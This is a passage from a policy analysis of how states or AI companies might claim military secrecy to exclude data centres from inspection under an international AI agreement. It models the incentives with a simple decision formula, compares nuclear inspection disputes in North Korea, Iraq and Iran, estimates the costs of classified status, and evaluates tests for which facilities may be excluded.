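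Some companies would profit from inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that if states could verify how buyers used exported AI chips, the United States could rely less on export controls that cover whole countries, and American companies could sell more. A chip maker might therefore lobby for inspections while its largest customers lobbied against them.

### Forms a strategic designation could take

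A state or company that labelled commercial training as military to avoid inspection would probably use arrangements that also have honest purposes. The simplest would be a small contract that covered a whole site. On the campus of 100,000 chips, designating the whole site as military would keep inspectors away from the 97,000 chips outside the enclave as well as the 3,000 inside it. The value of the contract would hardly matter, since one small secret project could be grounds for refusing inspection.

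A company and a government could also deliberately place classified and commercial work close together. Shared power lines, storage and maintenance staff would make it harder to inspect the commercial work without exposing the classified work, so the claim that inspections threaten security would become more accurate. But sharing these resources also saves money, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company did it to cut costs or to keep inspectors out.

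The company could instead move commercial training to government land so that officials could cite the data centre's surroundings as a reason to refuse inspection, as India did with facilities in a strategic hub. Again, the company might have moved there only because it needed land and power.

The government could also wait until someone asked for an inspection, and then award a contract or enlarge an existing enclave before the visit. Such a late designation deserves suspicion but does not prove a bad motive, because the request may have prompted officials to consider for the first time what foreigners could learn at the site. An early designation could still be dishonest, since a government that planned its excuse years ahead would have contracts, leases and building plans with convincing dates.

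### A simple model of the decision

A government deciding whether to make a strategic designation has to weigh the gain against the chance of failure. In a simple model, it designates the site if

(1 − q)V − qL − C > 0

V is the value to the state of training without inspection. L is the state's loss if someone overturns the claim that the training is military, and q is the probability that this happens. C is the cost of giving the site classified status, which the state pays either way.

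The condition is equivalent to q < (V − C) / (V + L). If V is 10, L is 15 and C is 1, the state designates when q is below 9/25, or 36%. It expects a net gain of 4 at a 20% chance of failure and a net loss of 3.5 at 50%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

| Change to the example | The state designates when q is below |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| V doubles to 20 | 54% |
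| L doubles to 30 | 22.5% |
| C rises to 4 | 24% |
| Inspectors succeed only after the training run ends | 60% |
| A rival's retaliation costs the state 5 | 16% |

The basic formula assumes that a state whose claim fails also loses the value of its uninspected training, which is true only if inspectors enter before the training run finishes. If they enter later, the state incurs the penalty but keeps the model. The condition then becomes V − qL − C > 0, and the state designates the training as military even if it is slightly more likely than not to lose the dispute. A ruling as slow as the appeals court's on Anthropic would come after the run had finished.

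V also depends on how much other states can learn without entering the site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes inspections, which need the suspected state's consent, from methods that do not, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and the analysis of customs data. A designation would not stop these methods. However, they mainly indicate how large a data centre is, and a state that had already declared the site would lose little by revealing its size.

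The model leaves out reciprocity. A rival could respond by designating its own data centres, and if this reduced the first state's payoff by 5 whether or not its claim was overturned, the threshold would fall from 36% to 16%. The model also leaves out reputation. Other governments may treat a refusal as a sign of guilt even if nobody overturns it, and may then trust the state less in other negotiations.

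Another simplification is to treat the state and the company as one decision-maker. The company may bear much of C, while the state would suffer most of the diplomatic damage in L. If the Pentagon paid for the secure rooms, the company could gain from a designation that left the country worse off.

Finally, the model does not account for real secrets. Suppose a state that keeps to the agreement has a military secret worth 10 and would lose the same 15 if reviewers wrongly rejected its claim. It would face the same 36% threshold as the cheat, so a review that overturned half of all claims would deter both from making them. A more accurate review could deter only the cheat. If reviewers overturned half of the false claims and a tenth of the true ones, the cheat would expect to lose 3.5 and the honest state would expect to gain 6.5.

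### North Korea's waste sites

After its safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records that samples contradicted this account. The plutonium did not match the waste that supposedly came from the same work, and neither matched the declared history of the fuel. North Korea might have had undeclared plutonium, anywhere from grams to kilograms.

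The IAEA suspected that two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre contained other waste that could have helped to resolve the question. American satellite images showed two structures that North Korea had not declared. According to a United Nations account, the North Koreans had tried to disguise them with trees and other camouflage.

North Korea let IAEA officials briefly visit one of the sites in September 1992. They saw what appeared to be a one-storey building under military control, and later received information that it had another level below ground. When the IAEA asked to return, North Korea replied that the site was military and had no connection to its nuclear work. It also objected to the IAEA's use of information from a third party.

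Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA, answered that the agency had no interest in non-nuclear military work, but that a military site was not exempt if the IAEA had reason to believe that access was relevant to safeguards. He offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets without weakening the inspection. The IAEA repeated the offer in April 1993, but North Korea did not accept it.

In February 1993 Blix formally requested access to both sites. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's Board found it in non-compliance and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. The Board took only about seven weeks to reject the military claim, but its decision did not get inspectors inside. Years later, the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, reported that North Korea still did not allow safeguards measures on the liquid waste tanks at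 its reprocessing plant. North Korea argued that its 1994 deal with the United States let it postpone answering questions about its past.

Inspectors therefore never established what was at the two sites. North Korea's 2006 nuclear test makes an innocent explanation less likely, but does not show what was under the floor in 1992. The dispute is a reason to define q in the model as the chance that inspectors actually get in, since a ruling in their favour may change little. The IAEA could also justify its suspicion with physical samples, which inspectors of a data centre would not have.

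### Iraq's presidential sites

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and admit inspectors from a special commission, UNSCOM. In late 1997 Iraq refused them entry to eight "presidential sites", and it cited national security, sovereignty and dignity in the dispute. *Iraq Strikes New Deal On Inspections at Special Sites* (Diamond and Leklem) describes a three-month standoff that ended on 23 February 1998, when an American-led attack may have been only days away. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan persuaded Iraq to admit the inspectors if diplomats accompanied them.

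The visits took place between 26 March and 2 April. Iraq objected on security grounds to aerial photography, satellite positioning equipment, detailed drawings of buildings and the examination of computers. The two sides reached temporary compromises, and the inspectors saw about 1,000 buildings. Iraqi officials often outnumbered them by at least five to one.

The inspectors found nothing prohibited, but the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998) shows that this proved little. The team had come to survey the sites, not to search them, and Iraq had been given more than a month to prepare. Most of the buildings were empty, and the sites outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers. Iraq said it had cleared them because it expected an attack. That explanation was believable, but the inspectors could not tell what the buildings had held.

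Iraq had not used the security argument to close every sensitive site. *UNSCOM Completes First Inspections at 'Presidential Sites'* (Leklem 1998) reports that inspectors had made short-notice visits to several such sites earlier in March, including their first to the Ministry of Defence. At the palaces, Iraq would accept only a limited series of visits, while UNSCOM expected continuing access. The two sides postponed that disagreement.

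After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had no active programme to make weapons of mass destruction, although some old chemical munitions remained. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the late 1990s may therefore have had a purpose other than hiding weapons. One explanation is that Saddam Hussein wanted to protect the security services that kept him alive, because he feared inspectors would pass information to his enemies. He had some reason to fear this, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that the United States had collected intelligence through UNSCOM, the UN inspection body.

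If that explanation is right, Iraq was protecting real secrets, though they belonged more to its ruler than to the country. Other governments still took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons, and that suspicion helped lead to the war. Refusing inspection can do a state great harm even when it is hiding no violation.

### Iran's Parchin complex

Parchin is a military complex of about 40 square kilometres with hundreds of buildings. In 2004 allegations surfaced that Iran was testing explosives there for a nuclear weapon. Iran denied this and allowed inspectors restricted visits in January and November 2005. NTI's *Parchin Military Complex (Nuclear)* reports that they saw nothing unusual and found no nuclear material in their samples, but could not go everywhere they wanted. SIPRI's *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin* reports that they had not asked to see the building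 later at the centre of the dispute.

The IAEA later received information that Iran had installed a large cylinder at Parchin in 2000 and constructed a building around it. The cylinder appeared designed to contain explosions of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. The IAEA asked to visit Parchin in January and February 2012, and Iran refused (IAEA 2012). Iran maintained that the complex was used only for conventional military work and that inspectors had already seen enough of it.

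Satellite images then showed that workers had covered the main building, altered its outer walls and replaced part of its roof, and that large amounts of liquid had run out of the building. Workers had also demolished five other buildings or structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

The IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, entered the building at Parchin on 20 September 2015, more than three and a half years after the first request. By then, Iran had reached a wider nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers. The Jordan Times' *Iran took samples for IAEA at suspect military site* reported that Iranian experts took the samples with no inspectors present. The IAEA said it had made sure that the samples came from the right place and had tracked them afterwards.

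Amano saw signs of recent refurbishment but no cylinder. Iran said it had always used the building to store chemicals for making explosives, but the samples contained none of the compounds that long-term storage would have left. New satellite images supported the claim that a large cylindrical object was at the site in 2000. But the samples contained only two particles of processed uranium, too few to connect the building with nuclear material.

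The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account of the building. It did not establish that the alleged tests had taken place, and it said that Iran's alterations had "seriously undermined" the agency's ability to check.

Of these disputes, Parchin comes closest to a strategic designation. The complex was military, and Iran used its status to delay access to one building whose purpose Iran probably misdescribed. Yet in 2014 Iran allowed managed access to a uranium mine, where the IAEA found Iran's activities consistent with its declarations. A government can therefore be open at one site while hiding something at another.

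### Reasons to believe a security claim

These disputes are weak evidence of how often governments make false claims. They became famous because the inspectors already had reasons for suspicion, while reasonable restrictions at compliant sites attract little attention. None of them involved a private company with customers and trade secrets to protect, so they are evidence about governments' motives more than companies'.

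AI weights are also worth stealing, because a thief who copied a frontier model would get the result of a training run without paying for the chips, electricity or research. Baker and colleagues consider only verification methods that could protect models, data and code from unauthorised access, especially theft. After the United States used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq, a government could reasonably worry that a rival's inspectors would spy too.

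Every frontier developer faces a risk of theft, with or without a defence contract, and managed access can reduce it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes monitoring devices for AI chips that might work even in a military data centre with no outside connections. The site would release only short statements of compliance that other states could verify. Scher and Thiergart estimated that devices able to monitor what chips were doing would take two to five years to develop. A government might be sincere in refusing to rely on unfinished technology.

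There appears to be no documented case of a state or company labelling commercial AI training as military to avoid inspection. This is only weak evidence that governments would behave honestly under an agreement, because they have no international inspections to avoid now. But it does leave no good reason to assume that motive behind the developers' existing contracts, which are more simply explained by the Pentagon wanting the models and the companies wanting to sell them.

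A government determined to cheat might also avoid designations, because each one would draw its rivals' attention to a site. It could instead try to train the model in an undeclared data centre, if it could hide one that large.

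## What classified status costs an AI company

Cost might discourage a state from making strategic designations even when it expects its claim to succeed. A company that ran its commercial training under the rules for secret work would need cleared staff, guarded halls and isolated networks, and many of its best researchers could not take part. In the model of the government's decision, these burdens make up most of C, the cost of giving a site classified status. Their size depends mainly on how much of the company must follow the rules.

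### Waiting for clearances

An employee of a defence contractor waits an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, according to official figures published by ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for cleared workers. The application takes 20 days, the background investigation 97, and the decision on its results another 126. A Secret clearance takes 197 days. The commercial chips on the 100,000-chip campus described earlier could reach 10^26 operations in about 30 days, so an uncleared team would wait eight times the length of such a run for permission to start it.

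A company can shorten the wait for clearances by hiring people who already hold them. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts the time to accept an already vetted worker within the Department of War at about two days. But few of those workers are likely to have trained a frontier model. The council also estimates that about 80% of workers start their jobs based on partial checks, before the final decision. Many of those jobs involve no classified material, so the figure is poor evidence that most of a developer's researchers could start classified work early.

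Investigations have become faster. The council reports that the time they take for the highest-risk posts, including Top Secret ones, fell from 157 days to 60. The 60-day figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which helps to explain why the contractors' average is 97 days. The improvement may not last, because pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 a few months later. GAO found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance increased between 2022 and 2025.

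The company pays little for clearances, since the government covers the cost of investigating contractors' staff. But it loses the work those people could have done on the secret project while they waited to be cleared.

### Halls, networks and investors

There appears to be no public price for making a hall of tens of thousands of AI chips fit for classified work, but a rough estimate is possible. If secure construction adds $1,000 per square foot to a hall of 200,000 square feet, the total is $200 million. The 97,000 commercial chips on the campus cost about $2.9 billion, assuming $30,000 each, so the secure construction would cost about 7% as much as the chips.

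Delay could cost more than construction. If all 97,000 chips stood idle while officials approved the hall, the company would lose about $140 million a month at $2 per chip-hour. Three months would cost about $420 million, and 18 months about $2.5 billion. These are upper limits, because a well-organised company would get the approval before the chips arrived or keep using them for ordinary work in the meantime.

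The isolated network would slow AI researchers down, because they download open-source software, read new papers and use online coding tools every day. In a classified hall, someone would have to check each file and bring it in through an approved route. There seems to be no published measurement of the slowdown. If every task took a fifth longer, six months of preparation would take just over seven, and a competitor with an ordinary network would gain about five weeks.

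Taking files out is harder, because a reviewer must confirm that they contain no secrets. A commercial developer's product is the model's weights, which a reviewer cannot read like a document. If the hall had handled secret data, the company might wait a long time for permission to sell the model, or never get it. If the hall had never held secret data, the government could approve the release quickly, but it would have trouble explaining why the hall needed to be classified.

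Foreign investors and customers add paperwork. Before clearing a company, the government asks about any agreements with foreign persons. Jane Dinkel, an industry representative, complained that answering this question takes months of internal coordination over irrelevant commercial arrangements (Information Security Oversight Office, 2026). A frontier developer with customers around the world would have many agreements to review. If foreign owners could influence the company, officials may also require it to change its governance, up to having Americans with security clearances vote the foreign owners' shares.

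These limits may not be severe for a company whose investors already have little power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned stock market listing, a company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. An independent trust will choose most of the directors, and the shares held mainly by "strategic business partners" will have almost no votes. Anthropic had obtained its Top Secret clearance well before the filing.

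Most of the burden of this review comes with the first clearance. A developer that has already been through the review for one small contract would face little extra trouble over its investors if it later wanted a whole campus classified.

### Researchers who could not stay

Classified status probably causes an AI company the most difficulty with staffing. Roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a July 2023 estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The share who are not US citizens must be lower, because some of the 70% have become citizens and others are Americans who studied abroad. The companies do not publish their own figures.

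Other evidence points to heavy dependence on foreign talent. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) found that all 11 researchers Meta named as joining its Superintelligence Lab when it announced the lab in 2025 were immigrants, and that seven came originally from China. The supply of new researchers looks similar. Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* reports that 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields at American universities come from abroad.

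The table estimates how many of 1,000 frontier researchers could work on a classified project. It counts 700 of them as born or educated abroad and varies the share of those 700 who hold US citizenship. It assumes that 85% of the US citizens among the 1,000 would apply for a clearance and get one. The citizenship shares and the 85% are guesses.

| Share of the 700 who are US citizens | Citizens among the 1,000 | Able to work on the project |
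|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 255 |
| 30% | 510 | about 430 |
| 60% | 720 | about 610 |

On these assumptions, the project would lose about 40% to 75% of the researchers. The 85% may be too high for this group, since officials weigh an applicant's foreign ties and many naturalised citizens have close family abroad. Some researchers would also refuse, as the Google employees who opposed classified work presumably would.

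The government would share this loss. Researchers excluded from a classified project could move to a competitor abroad, including in China, where companies and universities have rapidly caught up in training frontier models (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A designation meant to protect an American lead over China could therefore drive away some of the people who built it.

However, a company would not need to clear everyone. Uncleared researchers could test ideas on ordinary chips and pass the best ideas to a smaller cleared team, which would carry out the large run. This works only if the company keeps plenty of chips outside the classified hall. Just Security recommends a similar division for export controls, under which most employees need only basic screening and the few who can move a model's weights face rigorous checks.

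### The export restriction of June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly restricted access to two Anthropic models by nationality. Anthropic had released them on 9 June as versions of the same underlying model: Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted organisations. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 12 June the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give either model to any foreign person anywhere, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

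Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, according to Greenberg Traurig, another law firm. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day.

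In the 18 days it lasted, the restriction cut off paying customers, barred foreign employees from their own company's newest models and led Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, to sue. A classified project could exclude more employees, because permanent residents normally cannot get security clearances, although export rules do not normally count them as foreign persons.

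The episode is limited evidence about classified training, though. Most of the disruption occurred because there was no way to sort customers by nationality at short notice, and a training hall doesn't serve customers. A company planning a classified project would also have months to reassign its staff. The order covered two finished models, and Anthropic's account mentions no halt in training. A second order might do less damage because Anthropic, according to HSF Kramer, changed its privacy policy so it can collect data on users' citizenship.

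The companies' lobbying is better evidence that they would resist a citizens-only workforce. Just Security cites a report by The Information that officials had considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. The industry objected, and the government left the idea out of its executive order of 2 June. A developer that fought such a rule would be unlikely to volunteer for a stricter one unless it gained a lot in return.

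### Signs that the cost is falling

The strongest sign that classified work is becoming less burdensome is a Reuters story carried by Republic World, *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. Newer AI suppliers told Reuters that the Pentagon now brings them onto secret and top-secret systems in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer. These figures are the companies' own and concern finished products on military networks, which are a different and smaller job to approve than a training hall.

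National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in June 2026, lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the ways government agencies may help AI companies secure their models. This help could save a developer time even on unclassified work.

There is less evidence that the government pays for secure buildings. No public record appears to show it funding a classified training hall for any of the five developers. It could pay indirectly, because a company can charge some security costs to certain kinds of government contract. A data centre on a military base would also be protected by the base's fence and guards, though the company would still have to build the hall.

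Companies can avoid most of the building work by using someone else's secure infrastructure, as Anthropic did when it reached classified networks through Palantir and Amazon. Nicolas Chaillan, the founder of one such supplier, told German that the market was "probably" worth $2 billion. Renting makes defence work cheaper for companies that want it for its own sake, and it weakens the excuse for refusing inspection because the secrets stay in the supplier's building. But a developer that wanted an excuse could use the same suppliers' methods to set up a small secure enclave on its own campus.

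### When the cost would deter a false claim

Raising the cost, C, from 1 to 4 in the model lowers the threshold for q, the chance of losing the dispute, only from 36% to 24%. At the higher cost, a state would still be willing to make a false claim if it had a one in five chance of being caught. If V, the value of training without inspection, doubled to 20, the state would accept a risk of up to 46% with C at 4, compared with 36% at the original values of V and C.

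C could be far higher than 4 or close to zero, depending on what a company had to do to get its site excluded. The values in this table are again illustrative, and L, the loss if the claim fails, stays at 15.

| What the company must do to get the whole site excluded | V | C | The state designates when q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a label on the site | 10 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Build a small enclave | 10 | 1 | 36% |
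| Run all training under classified rules | 10 | 4 | 24% |
| The same, if isolation also delays the model | 6 | 4 | 10% |
| The same, if the company loses most of its researchers | 10 | 10 | Never |

A classified label costs a company almost nothing, and a classified enclave costs little more. On the example campus, the company could put 3,000 chips in a locked room staffed by perhaps 40 cleared citizens. Leaving those chips idle for three months would cost about $13 million, compared with $420 million for leaving the commercial halls idle. If the government could then declare the whole campus off limits to inspectors, the enclave would also shield the other 97,000 chips from inspection, while they continued training commercial models with foreign researchers on site and an internet connection.

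The restrictions on classified work would deter a company from using it to hide a large training run only if an agreement exempted no more than the part of a site that really operated under classified rules. The company would then have to put the entire run in that part, with its chips, engineers and data, and accept the delays and the loss of foreign staff. It would also need official approval for the weights before it could sell the model. A company that wanted a commercial product would have little reason to accept these conditions.

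Requiring excluded training runs to follow classified rules would add little burden to honest claims, because US law already requires this when a run really uses classified data. A state with a real secret has therefore incurred the cost of following those rules (C) before it asks for an exclusion, so the agreement adds that cost only for a state making a false claim.

Yet no drafting could make this deterrent fully reliable, because the government that wants the exclusion also controls much of the burden that classified status places on the company. The President can change the clearance rules, and officials can speed up approvals or pay for the hall. Subsidies would not reduce the total cost to the country, but they could remove the company's objection. Someone must still do the work, however, and if the government gave hundreds of foreign researchers access to a supposedly secret hall,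 its claim of secrecy would be hard to believe.

The burden would also differ between countries. A Chinese developer whose researchers were nearly all Chinese citizens would lose few of them to a citizens-only rule, while an American one might lose half. If the other burdens were also lighter for Chinese developers, the same rule could deter false claims in the United States but do much less to prevent them in China.

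## Tests for deciding which facilities may be excluded

An agreement that let states bar inspectors from secret facilities would need a rule for deciding which facilities qualify. Negotiators could choose from at least eight tests. The wording given for each is illustrative, and "party" means a state that has joined the agreement.

### Purpose, ownership and share of computing

**Exclusive military purpose** would follow the approach of the EU's AI Act:

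> A party may exclude a facility that only its armed forces or intelligence agencies use.

This test would exclude a data centre from inspection only if it had no civilian customers, as shown by its contracts, customer lists and register of computing jobs. Commercial training would therefore stay open to inspection. But the test would not protect secret work in a mixed facility, because a single commercial hall would open the whole site to inspectors. It would also exclude a site where the armed forces were training a forbidden model purely for their own use.

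**Government ownership or control** is easier to check:

> A party may exclude a facility if its government owns the building and the chips, or controls the site.

A test based on government ownership could be applied without entering a site, using land registers, leases and purchase records, but these do not show what the chips are doing. A company could sell a training hall to the government and rent it back to avoid inspection. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will be involved in the major AI projects of the future. If so, the test would exclude the sites that most need inspecting. A state that owned much of its industry could also exclude more sites than a state that relied on private companies, while a classified enclave in a company's own building would get no protection.

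**A minimum share of classified computing** sets a number:

> A party may exclude a facility if classified work used at least 25% of its computing in the past 12 months.

The state would have to give inspectors both the total and the classified chip-hours, but inspectors could not check the classified figure without entering the area the state wanted to close.

On the 100,000-chip campus described earlier, the enclave has 3% of the chips, so its secrets would get no protection. If the company raised that share to 25%, the government could close the whole campus to inspectors and shield three commercial chips for every classified one. The company could reach 25% by running pointless secret jobs. Filling 25,000 chips with them for a year would cost about $440 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a government that badly wanted a forbidden model might pay that.

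### How the site operates

**Full operation under classified rules** would make a state bear the costs of secrecy for everything it excluded:

> A party may exclude only an area where it applies its rules for classified work to every chip, network and worker.

The state could show the official approvals for the room and network, and the number of cleared staff. Inspectors could spot some contradictions from outside, such as a public internet connection or uncleared researchers with passes to the hall. However, each government writes its own secrecy rules and could relax them for a favoured company. Meeting this test also proves only that the work is secret, which doesn't rule out a forbidden training run.

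**Physical separability** limits the size of the excluded area:

An exclusion covers only the smallest area that contains the classified work. The area must have its own walls, doors, power line and network.

Inspectors could examine building plans, trace cables and meter the power without going inside. They would also need to know how fast a connection across the boundary could safely run. For the bandwidth limits described earlier, Scher and Thiergart suggest 1 megabit per second between groups of 128 chips. At that speed, moving Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model would take about 75 days. An enclave that needed a new commercial model could receive it on physical drives instead, and inspectors at the door could record the delivery. Scher and Thiergart also suggest metal enclosures to block hidden radio links.

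A clearly marked boundary is of little use if undeclared chips lie beyond it. Baker warns that an operator could hide chips in secret rooms at a declared data centre, or in areas that supposedly contain none. He proposes that inspectors watch the exits of rooms and buildings during searches.

This test is hardest to apply to a site where the company has thoroughly mixed secret and commercial work. Letting the government exclude the whole site would give companies a reason to mix the two, but letting it exclude nothing might expose secrets to inspectors. The agreement could instead give the company six months to separate the two kinds of work, with inspections under managed access in the meantime.

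### When and how the government makes its claim

**Declaration before any inspection request** is a test of timing:

> A party may exclude an area only if it declared the area at least 90 days before another party asked to inspect it.

A government could not then close a hall in the middle of a 30-day training run that had just aroused suspicion.

A state may not want its rivals to know that a secret site exists. Harack and colleagues describe cryptographic escrow, a method that could help. The state computes a short code from each entry on its list of secret sites and publishes only the codes. Nobody can work out an entry from its code, and the state cannot later substitute a different entry that matches. If another state asks to inspect one of the sites, the first state reveals that entry, and everyone can confirm it was on the original list.

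Harack and colleagues warn that the hidden list might contain lies, which could go undetected for a long time if no other party ever chose entries for the state to reveal. An early deadline would not stop a government from listing every large data centre in the country, and it could harm an honest state that suddenly needed a new secret site, for instance at the start of a war.

**Expiry and renewal** would prevent an exclusion from lasting by default:

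> An exclusion ends after 12 months. The party may renew it only after inspectors have checked the area's boundary and power supply.

Renewal can become automatic, as it did with the secrecy exemption at Groom Lake. Twelve months is also long enough for the campus's commercial halls to complete about twelve runs of 10^26 operations each. Expiry would be more useful for ending exclusions that are no longer needed, such as one for a contract that had ended.

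**Certification by a named senior official** would put someone's reputation at stake:

> The defence minister certifies in writing that the area contains classified work, that no commercial training takes place there, and that managed access would not protect the secrets.

A minister's signed statement is weak evidence because the minister belongs to the government that wants the exclusion. Its main value is that, if it is specific and dated, a whistleblower or a parliamentary inquiry may later be able to show it was false. A general statement that the site was "important to national security" would be almost impossible to disprove.

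### Five facilities

The table applies each test separately to five invented sites. In every case the government wants to exclude the whole site, has declared it early, renews on time and has the minister's signature.

- The campus has 3,000 of its 100,000 chips in a classified enclave.
- A company trains a commercial model in its own hall and later sells a copy to the military.
- A government-owned cluster of 2,000 chips tunes models on classified data.
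- An ordinary commercial data centre stands on land leased from the army.
- A developer trains commercial models at its own site, while its parent company builds military satellites elsewhere.

| Test used alone | Campus with a 3% enclave | Model later sold to the military | Government cluster | Data centre on army land | Developer owned by a defence contractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What needs protection* | *Enclave* | *Nothing* | *Whole site* | *Nothing* | *Nothing* |
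| Exclusive military purpose | Nothing | Nothing | Whole site | Nothing | Nothing |
| Government ownership or control | Nothing | Nothing | Whole site | Arguably whole site | Nothing |
| 25% classified computing | Nothing | Nothing | Whole site | Nothing | Nothing |
| Full classified operation | Enclave | Nothing | Whole site | Nothing | Nothing |
| Early declaration | Whole site | Whole site | Whole site | Whole site | Whole site |
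| Physical separability | Enclave | Nothing | Whole site | Nothing | Nothing |
| Expiry and renewal | Whole site | Whole site | Whole site | Whole site | Whole site |
| Senior certification | Whole site | Whole site | Whole site | Whole site | Whole site |

Early declaration, renewal and certification would wrongly exclude commercial training from inspection at four of the five sites, because a determined government can meet a deadline or obtain a signature for any site. They are useful only alongside a test of what happens at the site. Certification on its own is less strict than it looks, because nobody checks the minister's statement that no commercial training takes place there.

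The tests of purpose, ownership and share would expose the enclave's secrets, though managed access could still protect some of them. The purpose and share tests would protect the enclave if negotiators applied them room by room rather than to the campus as a whole. If negotiators instead measured the share across the whole corporate group, the satellite maker's secret work might exclude the developer's commercial training site from inspection.

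The result for the data centre on army land depends on what "control" means. The company owns the building and the chips, but the army runs the gate, and a government could call that control.

The tests of full classified operation and physical separability give the right answer at all five sites. However, these results depend on the facts in the table being true, and a government that wanted to cheat could build a site that meets both tests.

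### A combined rule

A state should have to meet several conditions at once:

1. Everything in the excluded area operates under the rules for classified work.
2. The area is physically separate and no larger than that work requires.
3. The state declared the area, openly or in escrow, at least 90 days before any inspection request.
4. The defence minister has certified specific facts about the area.
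5. The exclusion ends after 12 months unless the state renews it.
6. All the state's excluded areas together stay below a fixed limit on computing power.

The first two conditions protect real secrets without closing the surrounding commercial halls to inspectors. The next three make it harder to invent a claim during a dispute or keep one after the need has passed. None of the five would stop the armed forces from training a forbidden model in a properly guarded, fully classified hall, so the rule also needs a limit on size.

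Harack and colleagues suggest something similar for the early years of an agreement. States could exempt a small number of sites or computing jobs from some checks, and the limits on these exemptions could tighten over time. They point out that other states would also learn something from the number and size of the exemptions about how much computing goes to military AI. A state might see that as a drawback, but it would reassure the others.

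The limit can be based on the size of training run that the agreement prohibits. At the speeds assumed for the campus, one chip performs about 1.26 × 10^22 operations in a year, so about 7,900 chips would need a full year to reach 10^26 operations. The campus enclave and the government cluster have 5,000 chips between them, so one country could exclude both. It could not also exclude another enclave of 3,000, because the total would then be 8,000.

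A cautious agreement would set the limit well below 7,900 chips, because a training run can continue after an exclusion is renewed. It should also measure computing power rather than the number of chips, since newer chips are faster. A limit on size would do little to stop anyone from improving a finished commercial model inside an enclave.

The limit would place some burden on honest states too. A military that needed 20,000 chips to run models for its analysts would exceed it without training anything. Inspectors would then need some way to check the chips above the limit, such as devices that report only whether a large training run has taken place.

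### What existing proposals say about military sites

Scher and Thiergart's list of verification methods includes a rule against placing AI data centres with sensitive military facilities, because they say inspections are much harder inside a military installation, where visitors might learn unrelated secrets. They rate the rule as highly feasible within one to two years. It would rule out the data centre on army land, and it conflicts with the US Air Force's offer of land at five bases. But the rule is a one-sentence idea, isn't written as treaty text, and doesn't define "sensitive" or set a distance. It is also about data centres that are part of military installations, so it doesn't settle what to do about a private contractor with a classified enclave on its own campus.

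*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. States would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The treaty's articles contain no security exclusion, even for armed forces.

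Article VII of the draft allows for secrecy by having the treaty's technical body adapt its checks to a site's "sensitivity as relevant to national security". A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. In their notes, Scher and colleagues explain that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, but that someone must still confirm that no dangerous AI work takes place there. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance about a site's chips, the operator must switch them off, so a state that refused to cooperate would lose the use of them.

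The United States and China would be the first two members of the governing council, where each could veto the technical body's decisions. A challenge inspection would need both countries' agreement, so either could block one on its own territory. The draft has no exclusion clause, but this veto could have much the same effect for a suspected undeclared site.

The draft's lower limits also leave far less room for exclusions. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit the campus's 3,000-chip enclave could reach in less than ten days. It also prohibits further training above 10^23 operations for models that existed before the treaty, and the government cluster could pass that limit in about 35 hours. The calculation that allowed 7,900 excluded chips under a limit of 10^26 would allow only 79 under a limit of 10^24. With limits that low, inspectors or monitoring devices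 would have to check inside the classified areas.

The draft lets data centres stay in private hands and protects contractors who report violations, but it has no rule for companies with defence contracts. It does not define a "sensitive" site or require a state to prove that one qualifies. A government could argue that the commercial halls around an enclave deserve lighter checks as well. Scher and colleagues mention that another agreement might treat AI data centres as military facilities because they are so dangerous. If that agreement also used military purpose or government control as a test for exclusion, it could exclude the sites it was meant to cover.

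Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from advanced weapons and the plants that make or maintain them. Otherwise a state might have to move its chips quickly before inspectors could check them. They note that an inspector learns little from walking past AI hardware but may learn a great deal from walking past a weapon. The advice would help most with a data centre beside a missile factory and less with an enclave whose secrets are in the computing itself.

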